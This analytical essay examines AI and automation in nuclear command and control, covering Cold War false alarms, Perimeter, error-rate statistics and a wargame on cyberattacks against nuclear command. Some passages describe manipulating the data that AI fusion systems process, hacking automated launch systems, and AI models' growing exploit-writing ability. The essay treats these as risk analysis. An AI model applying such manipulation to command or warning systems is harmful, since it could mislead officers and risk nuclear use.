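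These hypotheses come from network theory, and no one has tested them on real nuclear forces. They also describe pure types, while real systems, such as early warning, are mixtures. In the Cold War, early warning depended on a handful of satellites that did little else. Losing even a few would have been crippling, but everyone knew that attacking them would be a grave step. Today many more sensors contribute, and machine learning can combine their data and fill the gaps if some fail, so warning depends less on any one sensor. But it now depends more on the few data centres that process the data, which have become hubs themselves.

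An attack that temporarily shut down one of these centres would mainly help an enemy who was ready to strike at once, and most centres should have backups. Schneider worries more about an attack on the data itself. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, she recalled her first job as a young officer in South Korea in the early 2000s, which was to watch a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. When a track appeared to be heading south, a more experienced colleague told her that only a few sensors were working at that hour and that they tended to malfunction in a particular way. Knowing this, she could distrust that track and still trust the rest of the screen.

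She doubts that she could do this today, because the picture combines data from so many sensors that she would have to believe all of it or none of it. She also fears that, because the output of AI products tends to sound confident, a successful manipulation would leave officers certain of something false.

Schneider does not seem to have settled which danger is worst. Her article concludes that attacks on data leading to accidental nuclear use are the most likely and most dangerous. In the podcast, she said that wars have begun deliberately far more often than by accident, and that certainty about an enemy's weaknesses now worries her more than uncertainty. The article also notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear alarms, especially when they suspect a cyberattack. That caution is reassuring, but automation would remove the person who exercises it.

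### How fear and overconfidence combine

A simple inequality shows how much fear and how much overconfidence it would take for a state to automate wrongly. It is only an illustration. A state automates if:

*chance of losing control × cost of losing control > believed chance of a wrongful launch × cost of a wrongful launch*

Here "losing control" means that a cyberattack leaves leaders unable to order retaliation when they need to. The chance of a wrongful launch is the risk that the automated system adds, and it covers the same period as the chance of losing control.

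Suppose losing control and launching wrongfully would each cause a loss of 100. The chance of losing control without automation is 2%, and the automated system's chance of a wrongful launch is 5%, which leaders believe is only 1%. They automate because they expect a loss of 1 with automation and 2 without it. The true expected loss with automation is 5, so their decision makes them less safe.

Correcting either problem would prevent the mistake. If the leaders knew the system's true error rate was 5%, they would refuse it, because the chance of losing control is only 2%. If they still believed the error rate was 1% but had cut the chance of losing control to 0.5%, they would also refuse. In this example they automate wrongly whenever the chance of losing control is between 1% and 5%. The more overconfident they are, the wider that range becomes, because a smaller chance of losing control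 is enough to persuade them to automate.

Above 5%, the inequality favours automation even for leaders who know the true error rate. This does not mean that a badly exposed state should automate control of its missiles, because the inequality leaves out the possibility that the state could repair its communications instead.

Treating the two failures as equally bad also makes automation look better than it probably is. A wrongful launch starts a nuclear war, while a failure to retaliate comes after one has already begun. If leaders rated the harm of a wrongful launch at 300, they would refuse the system even if they believed its error rate was only 1%, because the expected harm from a wrongful launch would be 3, compared with 2 from losing control. A supporter of automation could reply that an unreliable second strike invites attack, so losing control is also worse than it looks.

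The calculation also assumes that automation would completely solve the problem of lost control. If it restored the ability to retaliate in only a quarter of cases, the benefit would be 0.5 instead of 2, and the leaders should refuse it even at their mistaken error rate. The 2% is also a guess, and leaders who overestimate the cyber threat can make the same mistake even when their communications are sound.

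Schneider recommends making networks less vulnerable. More sensors, processing centres and types of weapon would make a network harder to disable, since an attacker would need a separate exploit for each. A state that wants few command posts, to keep control, can still connect them by different routes, such as satellite links, radio relays and cables. It can also keep manual procedures and train operators to know the weak points. The cheaper option is to protect a few hubs very well, but Schneider warns that it is hard to prove such defences will hold. IDA, an American defence research institute, similarly suggests that if the United States cannot afford to protect all of NC3 to the highest standard, it should defend a "thin line" of the most vital parts and have dedicated teams try to break in.

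Unlike attempts to correct leaders' beliefs about AI, these measures work even if leaders remain overconfident. Friedman's survey of national security officials found that a warning about overconfidence improved their judgements only modestly, so relying on correction alone would be unwise. But resilience will reduce the pressure to automate only if leaders believe in it, and a leader who suspects that an enemy is already hidden in the network may be hard to convince.

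### AI as a new point of attack

Automating a command system can increase the vulnerability that led a state to automate it, because, as Horowitz points out, opponents can attack the AI itself. Schneider thinks the algorithms in data-processing centres are especially open to manipulation, because the more complex they become, the less operators understand how they reach their results. Even a small manipulation, once discovered, could lead operators to distrust everything the system produces.

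Automated launch systems are also vulnerable to hackers. Lindsay illustrates this with the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which fires by itself if the Soviet Union is attacked. Hackers might disable a real one by cutting it off from its sensors, or accidentally set it off while looking around inside it.

In the inequality, these weaknesses raise the true chance of a wrongful launch. If the 5% came from tests without an attacker, the rate under attack might be 8%, and leaders who still believed it was 1% would not notice the difference. Rivals would also have more reason to develop exploits against the new system. If the state detected their attempts, it might become more frightened and automate further.

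AI also brings new suppliers into nuclear command. Isabelle Williams argues in Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that commercial firms, largely outside direct government control, are driving AI development. The people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. She wants every nuclear state to hold regular, independent reviews of how AI could contribute to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. These reviews would have to question old assumptions, including that engineers can adequately test a technology before relying on it.

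Some uses of AI don't feed this cycle. Scharre and Depp mention the Pentagon's work on AI for protecting nuclear command networks. Such protection could make leaders less afraid of losing control without giving AI any part in a launch decision.

### What AI hacking ability showed in 2026

Until recently, only large intelligence agencies could carry out the most sophisticated cyberattacks. AI is quickly getting better at parts of that work. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the cyber abilities of AI were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then substantially exceeded even that trend. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations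 because of its hacking ability.

The most careful public assessment of Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also describe a step change in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a report from Anthropic. They were most concerned that the model could combine individual weaknesses into complete attacks.

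The evidence about finding new flaws is less clear. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted around 1,500 serious flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the model's release. But Anthropic and its partners were also spending far more on finding flaws, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The rise in disclosures is also partly good news, because defenders can fix the flaws they know about.

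None of this shows that AI can break into nuclear command. The tests used web applications, browsers, operating systems and simulated networks, and the disclosures came mostly from commercial and open-source software. Much of NC3 uses specialised equipment and encrypted links that an attacker may be unable to reach without being physically close. Writing an exploit is only one of the steps Lindsay describes. However good a model is at it, an attacker still needs access to the target, intelligence about it, and a way to remain hidden for months. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer noted in 2023 that researchers had no large collection of NC3 vulnerabilities or exploits to study, and public tests of AI models have not produced one.

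In June, Senator Mark Warner said the head of US Cyber Command had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all" of America's classified systems within hours. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that this was an internal test in which the National Security Agency attacked its own networks. The journalist whose article spread the remark later said it would be a mistake to take it literally, since the result surely depended on other tools and particular conditions. Straight Arrow's account does not mention nuclear command, so the test is weaker evidence about those systems than it might seem.

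Some nuclear systems, however, share components, data centres or suppliers with the conventional military, and faster exploit development gives defenders less time to repair flaws in any of them. A state with weaker cyber defences than America's has more cause for concern.

Fear can also grow much faster than the danger. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) argues that the United States is increasingly using AI for "left of launch" operations, which aim to disrupt an enemy's missiles before they take off. Officials in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang can read about these operations and Warner's remark, but they cannot know how well American tools would work against their own command systems. If such news led the leaders in the example above to raise their estimate of the chance of losing control from 0.5% to 2%, they would go from refusing the automated system to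 adopting it, even if their networks were no easier to attack than before.

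## False alarms, Soviet automation and the problem of proving reliability

The error rates in these examples are invented because nobody knows the real ones. Most of the evidence about real warning systems comes from the Cold War, when American and Soviet computers several times reported attacks that were not happening. People caught the error each time, usually by checking the computer's output against a source that the fault had not affected. Some uses of AI would leave people without such a source to check against.

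### A simulated war on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The false alarm came from a test of new warning software. The U.S. Space Force describes the test as a simulation of a third world war meant for an offline backup system. The simulation instead reached the live system, which automatically passed the warning to other command posts. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern matched an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

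*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the incident for President Carter. The duty staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a real one. Within a minute, officers in the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. Officers concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false.

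*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency airborne command post, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown was much closer to the event, though he had a reason to reassure the president.

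Brown thought the episode reflected well on a "system design that places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes." But NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer and had not received the money. Its commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, the government then spent $16 million on a separate test site.

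Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that "there should be no errors in such matters." Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought the worry was reasonable. He told colleagues that such false alarms were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

### A 46-cent chip

The next serious failure came seven months later, from a faulty 46-cent chip rather than a test. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

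Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The count soon jumped to 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter. Within two minutes of the first alarm, Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, so the aircraft could escape if the attack was real. Six minutes after the first alarm, its screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen stayed clear for twelve minutes, then showed 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly already landed. The alert lasted about half an hour.

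Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, give three reasons why officers quickly stopped believing the screens. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of any plausible attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Officers could check the sensors because the satellites and one type of coastal radar sent their data directly to all four main command posts, including NORAD. If all the data had passed through NORAD's computers first, Strategic Air Command would have had only the faulty data.

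Programmers then added a check to catch the error if it recurred. It did on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the cause, and the check failed to stop it. Crews started their engines a second time. NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, and investigators settled on the chip as the cause. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that further tests could not make the chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

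One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at 3 a.m. from his military assistant, William Odom, who said that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and lasted half an hour, while officers dismissed the November one within minutes.

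Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Congress's auditors at the GAO told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because senior leaders controlled the many further steps between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the incidents, argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

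The senators also asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. The June alarm had left an "air of confusion" even after everyone agreed it was false. An enemy who could get into the network might create that confusion on purpose. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

### Petrov's five missiles

The best-known Soviet false alarm involved Oko, a satellite warning system that entered service too early. Its satellites looked for the glow of missile engines against the background of space. Podvig, in *Russian Early-Warning System*, reports that only seven of the first thirteen satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Eleven of the first 31 self-destructed after losing contact with the ground. The software also had faults, but the military still put Oko on combat duty in 1982.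 Although Oko did not use AI, its deployment closely resembles the premature adoption of AI in nuclear command.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. The officer in command of the bunker south of Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, detected nothing. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on software that could not handle reflected sunlight.

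Petrov knew Oko unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining its programs and worked shifts in the bunker to keep up with how they performed. Few officers will ever know an AI model that well, because people normally cannot see how a model reaches its conclusions, as Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out.

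His main reason was also something of a gamble, because he assumed he knew how an American attack would begin. A small opening strike meant to kill the leadership or blind Soviet sensors would have proved that assumption wrong. The radars were a sounder basis for doubt, but they could not have shown whether the attack was real until minutes after the first alarm.

Whether Petrov prevented a war is disputed. Horowitz writes that war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) argues that this account wrongly assumes that Soviet policy was to launch on warning. The Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, so Petrov's superiors could have waited for the first explosions. The second account is probably closer to what would have happened,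 but frightened leaders do not always follow doctrine, and the Soviet leadership was very frightened in 1983.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders doubted they could count on anyone surviving an attack to order retaliation. In a secret speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, described the agency's main objective from 1981 as not missing enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany and new cruise missiles in Britain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Kremlin believed these weapons could kill the Soviet leadership with virtually no warning.

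Perimeter was largely a response to that fear. The National Security Archive's account, which relies on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes a semi-automatic system that would activate under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions combined with a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep underground bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. Some players in the wargame by Schneider and her colleagues also chose a "dead hand" system.

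Most accounts of Perimeter agree on its purpose, the command rockets and some human role, but they disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In the version Horowitz considers most common, Perimeter would alert the General Staff after detecting an attack and pass launch authority to local commanders only if nobody replied. The National Security Archive thinks it may have been operational as late as the early 1990s, but says only Russian declassification could settle how it developed. The biggest gap is how much discretion the officers in the bunker had. Perimeter was a form of predelegation if they could weigh the evidence and refuse, but close to automated launch if their orders were to press the buttons whenever the conditions were met.

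Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that Perimeter left launch orders to so few people and relied on so much automation. But a leader who trusts a backup like Perimeter has less reason to act on a doubtful warning, because waiting no longer means losing the chance to retaliate. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, however, so the system could not deter an attack on the leadership.

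Requiring several conditions at once makes a false launch less likely only if the conditions are unlikely to be falsely met together. An intruder who cut communications and fed the sensors false signs of explosions would satisfy both conditions. No public record shows that Perimeter ever came close to launching, by mistake or otherwise. That is reassuring, but it is almost no evidence of how reliable the system was, because nobody knows how often its conditions came close to being met.

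Perimeter is the best historical precedent for the fear that cyberattacks might drive states to automate. The Soviet Union expected to lose its leaders and built an automated backup, but even under that pressure, by most accounts, it kept people in the final step.

### What a clean test record proves

Showing through testing that a system rarely fails takes many tests. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. So after *n* tests with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

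The sober leaders in the first example of premature adoption would accept no more than one error per 1,000 ambiguous events. To show that a system met this standard, testers would need to see it handle 3,000 such events without a mistake. One mistake would raise the requirement to about 4,700 events.

Hart and Goldwater reported that between January 1979 and June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Only four cases went on to a more senior threat assessment conference, and none reached the final stage, which includes the president. At that rate of about 98 possible threats a year, a new system running alongside the old one would need about 30 years to encounter 3,000.

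Few systems stay the same for 30 years, and each important change to the software makes earlier tests weaker evidence of its reliability. NORAD's computers were already hard to check. In 1981 the GAO counted 84 of them, running more than 10 million software instructions, and concluded that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions."

These events can only be used to estimate the rate of false alarms. Testers would need real attacks to estimate how often a system would miss one. There have been none, so *n* is zero and the formula sets no limit on the rate of missed attacks.

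### Training on attacks that never happened

Developers of machine-learning systems face the same gap before testing starts. They have recordings of real missiles because states test missiles and fire them in exercises. One of the four threat assessments was about a Soviet training launch in March 1980 that briefly seemed to be heading towards the United States. Developers also have thousands of readings that turned out to be harmless. A program could learn from these what a launch looks like, but it would have to learn what an attack looks like from simulations.

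The 1979 alarm shows one way this could go wrong. The false data came from a simulated attack designed to look real. A program trained on similar simulations would presumably have identified the data as an attack with high confidence. The officers realised the alarm was false because they checked whether the satellites and radars had detected anything. Designers could build that check into the software too, but only if they had thought of this failure.

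Testers should use simulation, which can supply millions of cases, but a million clean runs show only that failures are rare in the simulated world. If its designers left out the reflections that caused Oko's false alarm, the system could pass every run and still fail under those conditions in orbit. An enemy would also look for cases the designers had missed. The problem grows when many systems interact. Shanahan, the retired general, writes that no current model or simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames essential but not sufficient.

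### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

Even a system with a known and very low error rate can mislead people, because attacks are so rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one ambiguous event in 10,000 is a real attack, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm for only 0.1% of harmless events.

Now imagine a million ambiguous events. About 100 are attacks, and the sensor detects 99 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and the sensor raises about 1,000 false alarms. So there are about 1,099 alarms, of which 99 are real:

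*99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) = about 9%*

An officer who sees an alarm should therefore think it about 91% likely to be false. Someone who has heard only that the sensor is "99% accurate" could easily think the alarm is very likely real, and people's tendency to defer to machines would make this mistake more likely.

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about one of the 1,000 false ones. If both sensors raise an alarm, the chance of an attack rises from 9% to 99%. If the first raises an alarm and a working second sensor detects nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The officers of 1979 and 1980 were in effect doing this calculation when they looked for the satellite and radar data.

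If both sensors draw on the same corrupted data, the second will repeat the first's mistake, and the chance stays at 9%. Real systems will often fall in between. The table shows how the result changes when some of the first sensor's false alarms come from a fault that also affects the second.

| Share of false alarms caused by a common fault | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
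| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 49% |
| All | 9% |

If just one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that affects both satellite and radar warnings, the odds that an attack is real when both report one fall from near-certain to about even. Merging the two sources of data in a single model creates this risk, even if the model makes fewer errors overall. A state that merges the data could avoid the problem by also sending the raw readings to its command posts, as the United States did with some of its sensors in 1980.

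Some states may have only one good type of sensor. According to the Nautilus Institute, several Soviet-built warning radars ended up outside Russia after 1991, while most of the warning satellites neared the end of their working lives. Russia has since rebuilt much of its network, but a December 2025 headline in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* describes the satellites as "not in good shape". Without them, Russia would have less warning and no independent check on its radars.

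The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. If leaders in a crisis believe that one ambiguous event in 100 is an attack, the same single alarm becomes 91% likely to be real. Taking it more seriously would be right if the danger had risen that much, but if leaders had only frightened themselves, a false alarm from an unchanged sensor would look convincing. Soviet leaders in 1983 were fearful enough that this could have happened, so it was fortunate that the alarm stopped with Petrov, even if Podvig is right about Soviet doctrine.

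### How much to conclude from near misses

Brown and Sagan drew opposite lessons from the American alarms. Brown thought the system had corrected its errors before they could spread, while Sagan thought a badly designed organisation had learned too little because it blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes. Brown was right that several separate checks worked. But the failed repair of June 1980 supports Sagan, as does the refusal to pay for a test computer until after the accident it might have prevented. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* notes that false events were still occurring several years later.

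The absence of accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Missile-warning radars have operated for about 65 years, so the 3/*n* rule only rules out annual chances above about 4.6% of a false alarm causing war. At a rate just below that, such a war would be about 90% likely within 50 years. The true rate may be far lower, but the clean record alone cannot show it. The record is also a biased sample, because people could not study it if the worst had happened.

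The known incidents are also a biased sample, so counting famous near misses cannot produce a useful accident rate. Most come from the United States, which has released the most documents, and even there the public learned of a brief false alarm on 28 May 1980 only decades later. NORAD's staff thought that computers or communications equipment sent false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. Little is known about false alarms in China, India, Pakistan or North Korea.

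The cases can show how warning systems fail and how people notice. The failures came from test data, a worn-out chip and sunlight, and the people who caught them had other sensors to consult and a few minutes to do it. Even a sceptical officer whose only source was one AI-generated picture of the situation would have neither Petrov's knowledge of the software nor the direct sensor feeds available in 1980.

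None of these systems used machine learning, so the cases cannot show how often a modern program would make such mistakes, and it might make fewer. A simple automatic comparison between NORAD's messages and the direct sensor data would have exposed both American errors in seconds. The military later ordered its officers to make that comparison by hand before alerting the bombers. Known near misses also tend to be cases in which a computer failed and a person noticed. If software filtered out a bad reading that a tired officer would have believed, there would probably be no alarm or investigation, and so no record for historians to find.

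## The wargame on cyberattacks against nuclear command

Historians can study Cold War warning failures, but they have no case of a leader in a nuclear crisis who knew that an enemy had hacked the system controlling his weapons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer created that situation in a wargame and published the results in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They wanted to know whether players would strike first, hold back, or become dangerously sure of their own cyber weapons.

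The International Crisis Wargame ran between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams. Its clearest result was that the only teams that used nuclear weapons were ones that believed their cyber weapons could disable the enemy's nuclear command. The game also produced some of the most direct evidence that fear of a cyberattack can lead people to hand a launch decision to subordinates or machines, but this evidence is much more limited.

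### How the game worked

Each team of four to six players formed the cabinet of a fictional country called Our State, with roles such as head of state, defence minister and intelligence adviser. Our State and its neighbour, Other State, were equally strong, and both could launch nuclear weapons from land, sea and air.

In the land-grab scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State where many people share Other State's ethnicity. It announces that it now rules the region and will protect it by any means, "including the nuclear option." In the invasion scenario, Other State has invaded Our State and mobilised its nuclear forces, and players learn that it is considering using them first. The results cover 115 teams for the land grab and 97 for the invasion.

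Facilitators followed a script, the Hoover Institution's *Facilitator Game Overview*, to give every team much the same experience. Teams had up to 50 minutes to write a plan for the land grab and 30 minutes for the invasion, and they could vote if they disagreed. When players asked for facts missing from their briefing papers, facilitators told them to use their best judgement.

The researchers randomly assigned teams to four conditions, which differed only in what the teams read about cyberattacks on NC3 in two handouts. Teams with an exploit learned that they had a new way into Other State's NC3, with "a high probability of success". Using the exploit would stop Other State from launching nuclear attacks for an unknown length of time. The exploit was fairly covert, although Other State might eventually trace it, and nobody knew how long the access would last.

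Teams with a vulnerability read almost the same description with the two states' roles reversed. Intelligence reports said that Other State had such an exploit against Our State, and it was "unclear how to mitigate" the weakness. Some teams were told of both an exploit and a vulnerability, and some of neither. The similar wording let the researchers compare how people judged a cyber weapon when they held it and when an enemy did.

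Each team recorded its decisions on a form. Players ticked any of sixteen actions, from diplomacy to nuclear attack, then described their plan in their own words and ranked their objectives. The form had boxes for a nuclear alert and for a cyberattack on nuclear command, but none for predelegation or automation, so a team that wanted either had to think of it unprompted and write it down. Afterwards each player filled in a survey about the reasons for the team's choices.

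| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Land grab: number of teams** | 27 | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| Put nuclear forces on alert | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Invasion: number of teams** | 24 | 26 | 23 | 24 |
| Planned a cyberattack on NC3 | 82% | 92% | just over 30% of these two groups combined | just over 30% of these two groups combined |
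| Used nuclear weapons | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

### Teams with an exploit took more risks

Most teams responded to the land grab with diplomacy, sanctions and defensive measures, regardless of what their handouts said. They were far more aggressive in the invasion scenario, where 85% ordered air attacks and 81% put nuclear forces on alert, but only 9% used nuclear weapons. Several players wrote that avoiding nuclear war mattered more to them than almost anything else.

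The 21% and 11% in the table amount to five teams and three teams. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all eight would be among the 50 teams that had one is about 1 in 270, so luck is a poor explanation. (The overall figure of 9% suggests nine teams and not eight, so the published numbers seem to be off by one somewhere.)

The difference between the 21% and the 11% is much less reliable. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about three times in ten, so the difference is not good evidence that a state with an exploit becomes half as dangerous once it learns that it is vulnerable too.

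The results for nuclear alerts follow the same pattern as those for nuclear use, but the evidence is weaker. In the land grab, about 22 of the 57 teams with an exploit went on alert, compared with about 16 of the 58 teams without one. A gap of that size would occur by chance roughly a fifth of the time. In the invasion, almost 90% of teams with an exploit went on alert, which implies that a little over 70% of the others did. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on alert.

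The written plans help explain why an exploit made teams bolder. For the invasion, Schneider and her colleagues found 43 plans that explicitly discussed counterforce attacks on Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on a cyberattack, and another 19 combined one with air strikes or other attacks. The other four did not include a cyberattack, and none of those teams had an exploit. One team with an exploit planned to hack Other State's nuclear command, destroy its nuclear weapons by conventional means, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

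This is close to what Gartzke and Lindsay predicted, because an exploit gives a state a reason to act before its advantage disappears. The plans suggest that people see this opportunity quickly, even with only half an hour to think and no training in strategy.

Teams that were vulnerable themselves held back from using their exploit only when the stakes were fairly low. In the land grab, 45% of teams with only an exploit used it, compared with about half that share of teams that were also vulnerable. In the invasion, 92% of the vulnerable teams used it, compared with 82% of teams with only an exploit. Some teams treated their vulnerability as a reason to attack. One wrote that it had to assume its own NC3 was compromised and would hit Other State's "to buy time".

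Many players also described the cyberattack as the "less escalatory option" because it was covert and virtual. They may have been wrong, since a government that discovered the intrusion might fire. Nobody played Other State, so no team learned how its target would react.

The increase in exploit use between the two scenarios, from 45% to 82%, is harder to interpret than the differences between conditions, because all the teams that played both scenarios played the land grab first and the invasion second. Many players who held back their exploit in the land grab said they were saving it for later, and the invasion was their last chance to use it. Facilitators had told players to treat the scenarios as unrelated, but those answers suggest that many did not. Some of the increase may therefore have occurred because the game was ending, not because the invasion posed a greater danger.

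### What counted as overconfidence

High use of the exploit is not enough to show that players were overconfident. Nobody rolled dice or judged whether an attack had worked, so the exploit had no real success rate to compare with players' confidence in it. Players had also read that it had a high probability of success, so a team that used it was only believing what the researchers had said.

A better sign is that players tended to trust the weapon when they held it, but some assumed they could deal with the same weapon when it was aimed at them. Many vulnerable teams planned to patch the network or demonstrate its resilience, even though the handout said that nobody knew how to fix the weakness.

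The best evidence comes from the teams that had no exploit. In the invasion, a little over 30% of them (about 15 of 47) planned to attack Other State's nuclear command anyway, and many made the attack central to their plan. These players had read that they had no access to Other State's NC3, so their belief in the weapon came from before the game.

The form may have encouraged them, because every team saw a box for a cyberattack on nuclear command, and some players probably took it as a hint that their country could carry one out. Even so, they were optimistic to base a plan for avoiding nuclear war on a weapon that their briefing said they lacked. Schneider and her colleagues had not expected players to be so confident. They suggest that later studies vary the description of the exploit to see whether players' confidence changes.

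These findings concern trust in cyber weapons, and they matter for AI in nuclear command mainly because an overconfident attacker gives its opponent a reason to automate. The researchers reported no measurement of whether leaders would also trust the automated system too much. They wrote that some players replaced uncertainty about their networks with a "(perhaps misplaced) certainty in autonomous nuclear launch decisions", but they inferred that certainty from the plans.

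The inference is plausible, but teams could choose the same plan for different reasons. A team might automate because it thinks the machine is reliable, because it thinks an unreliable backup is better than none, or because it hopes to scare the enemy. Evidence about the machine's error rate could change the mind of a team that overestimates the machine, but it probably wouldn't sway a team that is bluffing.

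### Vulnerable teams held back, and some gave up control

Knowing about a vulnerability did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60% in the land grab scenario and 48% in the invasion scenario said the vulnerability had restrained their nuclear use. No team's plan linked a nuclear strike to fear about the team's own networks.

None of the 23 teams that had only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons in the invasion. This is evidence against the prediction that a frightened state will strike first, but it comes from few teams. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for clean test records, the result rules out only true rates above about 13%. A rate of 10% would be alarming in real crises and could easily go unseen in this game.

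Some of the restraint also came from doubts that the nuclear weapons would work. One player explained that the team did not think it could use its nuclear weapons, given Other State's exploit. Another had "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". Leaders who hold their fire for this reason have not become more peaceful, and they have a strong reason to look for a way to make the weapons work.

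*Hacking Nuclear Stability* quotes four vulnerable teams whose plans did this. In the land grab, one team authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to tell Other State so. In the invasion, one team would "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces, and another would protect its NC3 by moving it to "an autonomous level". The third team there would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to launch if Other State attacked with nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war.

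These triggers would be dangerous in a real system. A commander allowed to launch after a successful attack on NC3 has to tell an attack from a malfunction, which officers in 1980 could not do immediately when a 46-cent chip failed. It is also unclear how a machine, or a submarine captain out of contact with land, would know that the country had lost the war. The teams wrote these rules in under an hour and did not have to work out the details.

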